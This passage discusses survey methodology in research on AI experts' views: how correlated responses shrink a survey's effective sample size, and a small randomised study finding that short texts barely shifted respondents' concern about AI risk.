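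Shared sources also make surveys less informative than they look. Suppose that 125 respondents fall into ten equal groups, and that the answers of any two members of the same group have a correlation of 0.5 on timelines and 0.5 on methods. The 125 responses then provide about as much evidence on whether timelines and methods are related as responses from 32 independent people would. The 95% interval around a correlation of zero widens from about ±0.18 to about ±0.35, so even a fairly strong link could arise just because a few influential people happened to hold both views.

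Written arguments may influence people less than their colleagues do. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress in the near future and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, with no statistically significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also weak exposure compared with months of working beside people who expect AGI soon.
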